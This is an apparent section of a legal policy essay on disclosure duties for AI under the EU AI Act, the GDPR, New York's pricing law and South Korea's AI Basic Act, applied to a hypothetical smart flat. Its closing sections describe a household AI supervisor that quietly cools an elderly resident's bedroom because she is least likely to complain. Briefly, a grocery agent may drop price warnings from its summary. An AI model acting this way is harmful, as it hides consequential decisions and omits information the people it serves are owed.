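The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, which sell AI systems under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are either AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as hiring and credit scoring, or AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

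The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to begin. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which gives the following dates for the articles most relevant here.

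| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers must tell workers about high-risk systems at work, and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them | The same dates, though the duty to people outside work covers only listed uses |
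| 50 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one is reading their emotions or sorting them by their bodies | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions based on listed high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The delay is longer for high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates. Under the amended Article 111, they come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. A private company that buys scoring software in autumn 2027 might therefore never have to tell anyone about it under Article 26. Frequent updates could bring the software under the Act, but people may argue for years about which updates count as significant.

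Article 14 is also hard to apply to agents. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of human oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can step in, but an agent takes many small actions with few such moments. No court has ruled on whether their alternative, a set of rules written in advance, satisfies the article.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but it is unclear whether they can use it yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date for provisions without dates of their own, and Article 86 is one of these. The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Somebody refused a loan today could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses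 is enough by itself for the right to apply. The lender would probably reply that Article 111 exempts its older system anyway, and the lender's argument seems stronger.

Article 50 is therefore the only one of the four that clearly works in December 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the duty, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines cover systems that exchange information or actions directly with a person, and exclude spam filters, recommender systems and software that only collects data. An agent that books, negotiates or writes messages must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a general statement that a website's services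 use AI.

The European Commission warns of notice fatigue, or "banner blindness". It thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is usually enough, with reminders where the risk is greater, such as when the person is elderly or when somebody needs to control an agent's actions. It also suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and permissions, which is close to what Chan and colleagues proposed.

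### Automated decisions and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act and already applies in full. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

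Two judgments have strengthened these rights. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having someone else act on the score. In February 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone wasn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the claim.

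These rights may change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating those changes when the AI Omnibus became law in the summer of 2026.

The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. The Court of Justice read a similar exemption in the EU's earlier data-protection directive narrowly in 2014, when it held that a Czech man's home camera wasn't exempt because it also filmed the public street. It is easier to argue that a camera filming only the inside of a flat is exempt, but the carer is at work there. France's data-protection authority advises that people who work in a private home must be told about any cameras and what they are for. In France, then, the adults should tell the carer about the hall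 camera, whether or not it uses AI.

The companies behind the devices can't use the household exemption. If the camera's maker keeps footage for its own purposes, the carer can ask the maker for a copy of her data, but she would first have to know that the camera exists, who made it and that it had recorded her.

### Labels on prices

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence beside it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The exceptions include ride-hailing fares that use location only to work out distance and time.

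The sentence is short, hard to misread and appears when people are about to pay. But it doesn't tell shoppers whether the algorithm has raised or lowered their price, so they can only look elsewhere. If nearly every shop displays it, people will stop noticing it. It also wouldn't have appeared on Instacart's price tests if, as the company maintains, it assigned shoppers to prices at random without using personal data. EU consumer law has the same limit. Since May 2022, it has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but prices assigned at random aren't personalised.

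Both laws are written for a person who looks at the price. In the flat, the grocery agent compares the shops and fills the basket, so the label might appear on a page that only software reads. The agent could pass the warning on, but it might equally leave it out of the summary as clutter. Neither law seems to specify whether showing the label to a customer's agent counts as showing it to the customer.

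### South Korea's affected person

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to recognising bystanders than the EU's AI Act does. It distinguishes the *user* of an AI product from the *affected person*, someone whose life, safety or basic rights the product significantly affects. Under the Act, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

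The duty to give notice in advance is narrower. Companies must tell users, but not affected people, when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that covers areas such as healthcare, energy supply, hiring and loans. A Korean carer in a flat like this one would count as an affected person under the law, but she would still have to find out about the system before she could ask for an explanation. The fines are also small, at up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Separately, Korea's data-protection law lets people refuse fully automated decisions that have a major effect on them, or ask for an explanation.

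### The flat under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it doesn't require the adults to notify anyone. The European Commission stresses that the companies behind the products are still bound by the Act, so any disclosure in the flat has to be built into the products.

| System | What the AI Act requires | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, car charger, energy meter | Probably nothing | Nobody |
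| Door lock, hall camera, shared calendar | Nothing, while only the household uses them | Nobody |
| Fall sensor | Design for human oversight from August 2028, if it is a high-risk medical device | Nobody, in a private home |
| Grocery agent | Disclosure that it is an AI and whom it acts for, since August 2026 | The adults, and any shop staff it writes to |
| Supervisor | The same | Anyone it speaks or writes to |

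The fall sensor is the hardest to classify. Its AI will probably count as high-risk if the maker sells it as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, but may not if the maker sells much the same sensor as a convenience for families. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on such questions were still a draft in July 2026.

Even the light duties of Article 50 probably don't apply to the heating. The European Commission accepts that people needn't be told they are dealing with an AI system if this is obvious, and gives "ambient-AI embedded in home appliances" as an example, as long as the AI only helps to run the appliance. Under the same guidelines, companies can't rely on this exception where elderly people are among the likely users and the interaction is less obvious to them. Old people use home appliances as much as anyone,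 so the two passages are consistent only because Article 50 deals with the risk that people mistake a machine for a human being. The grandmother doesn't mistake the heat pump for a person, but she also doesn't know that a program turned it down, and Article 50 doesn't address that.

If she asked the voice assistant why her room was cold, the supervisor would be interacting with her. Its maker would then have to make sure she knew she was talking to an AI, and would probably have to remind her from time to time because of her age. The maker wouldn't have to tell her about the savings rule.

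The carer is in much the same position. If the supervisor texts her to change the time of her visit, the message must disclose that an AI sent it for the household. The Act doesn't require anyone to tell her that the lock logs her arrival or that the camera films it. Professional users of a camera that estimates visitors' ages or moods would normally have to notify the visitors, but a family would not.

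She has more protection against her employer. If the care agency used AI software to rate its carers' performance from the lock's records, the software would be a high-risk system under the AI Act. From December 2027, the agency would have to tell her and her representatives before it started using the software, unless the software was old enough to be exempt. If the agency put her arrival times in an ordinary spreadsheet, the AI Act wouldn't apply, but the GDPR would still require the agency to tell her what it was doing with the data.

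### Low-risk parts and a consequential whole

The AI Act mostly regulates each system separately, according to the purpose its provider gives it. In the flat, the lock opens the door, the calendar stores appointments and the heating controller keeps rooms warm. The supervisor can combine their data to work out that the grandmother will be alone after half past seven, hasn't left her chair and never complains about the temperature, so her bedroom is the easiest place to save money. None of the other systems could have reached that conclusion alone, and no duty to disclose arises when the supervisor reaches it. The European Commission leaves messages between AI systems outside Article 50 if their output isn't meant to reach a person, which excludes a command to the heat pump even though it affects her within the hour.

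The Omnibus makes it harder for regulators to classify the supervisor, which is also an AI system, as high-risk in its own right. In the Future of Life Institute's text of the amended Article 6, AI used solely for automation, convenience or optimisation, with no bearing on safety, isn't a safety component. That seems to describe a supervisor that saves money on electricity. Under the next paragraph of the article, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, as a heating supervisor's crash in January could. But this matters only if the supervisor belongs to a product that is covered by one of the listed laws and needs an outside safety assessment. An assessment that concerns only radio interference doesn't count, which excludes many devices whose main legal hurdle is their Wi-Fi.

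More fundamentally, the word "malfunction" doesn't describe what happens when the supervisor lets the bedroom fall to 19 degrees to save 1.20 euros. The supervisor is working as designed, so a test for failures wouldn't find one.

Other EU laws offer some protection. The general rules on product safety already require makers to consider how a consumer product will behave when connected to others, and how it will affect older people. A new directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, makes connections between products relevant to whether one is defective, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, including a bystander, so the grandmother wouldn't need to be the customer. These laws give makers a reason to build in a minimum temperature, but they don't require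 anyone to tell her about a decision, and she could claim only after being injured and tracing the injury to the supervisor.

Closing the gap by adding household supervisors to the list of high-risk uses would require Parliament and the member states to change the law, because the Commission can add uses only within the areas the Act already names, and the private home isn't one of them. A modest change would be to make the supervisor's provider responsible for disclosing what the combined systems do. The duty could apply whenever a supervisor uses data from several systems to make decisions that affect a resident's health or that record a visitor. The provider would have to supply a one-page list of those decisions for the household to put up by the door, and a sign in each room whose heating the supervisor controls. A family might not display the list, but the motorised dial would be much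 harder to hide.
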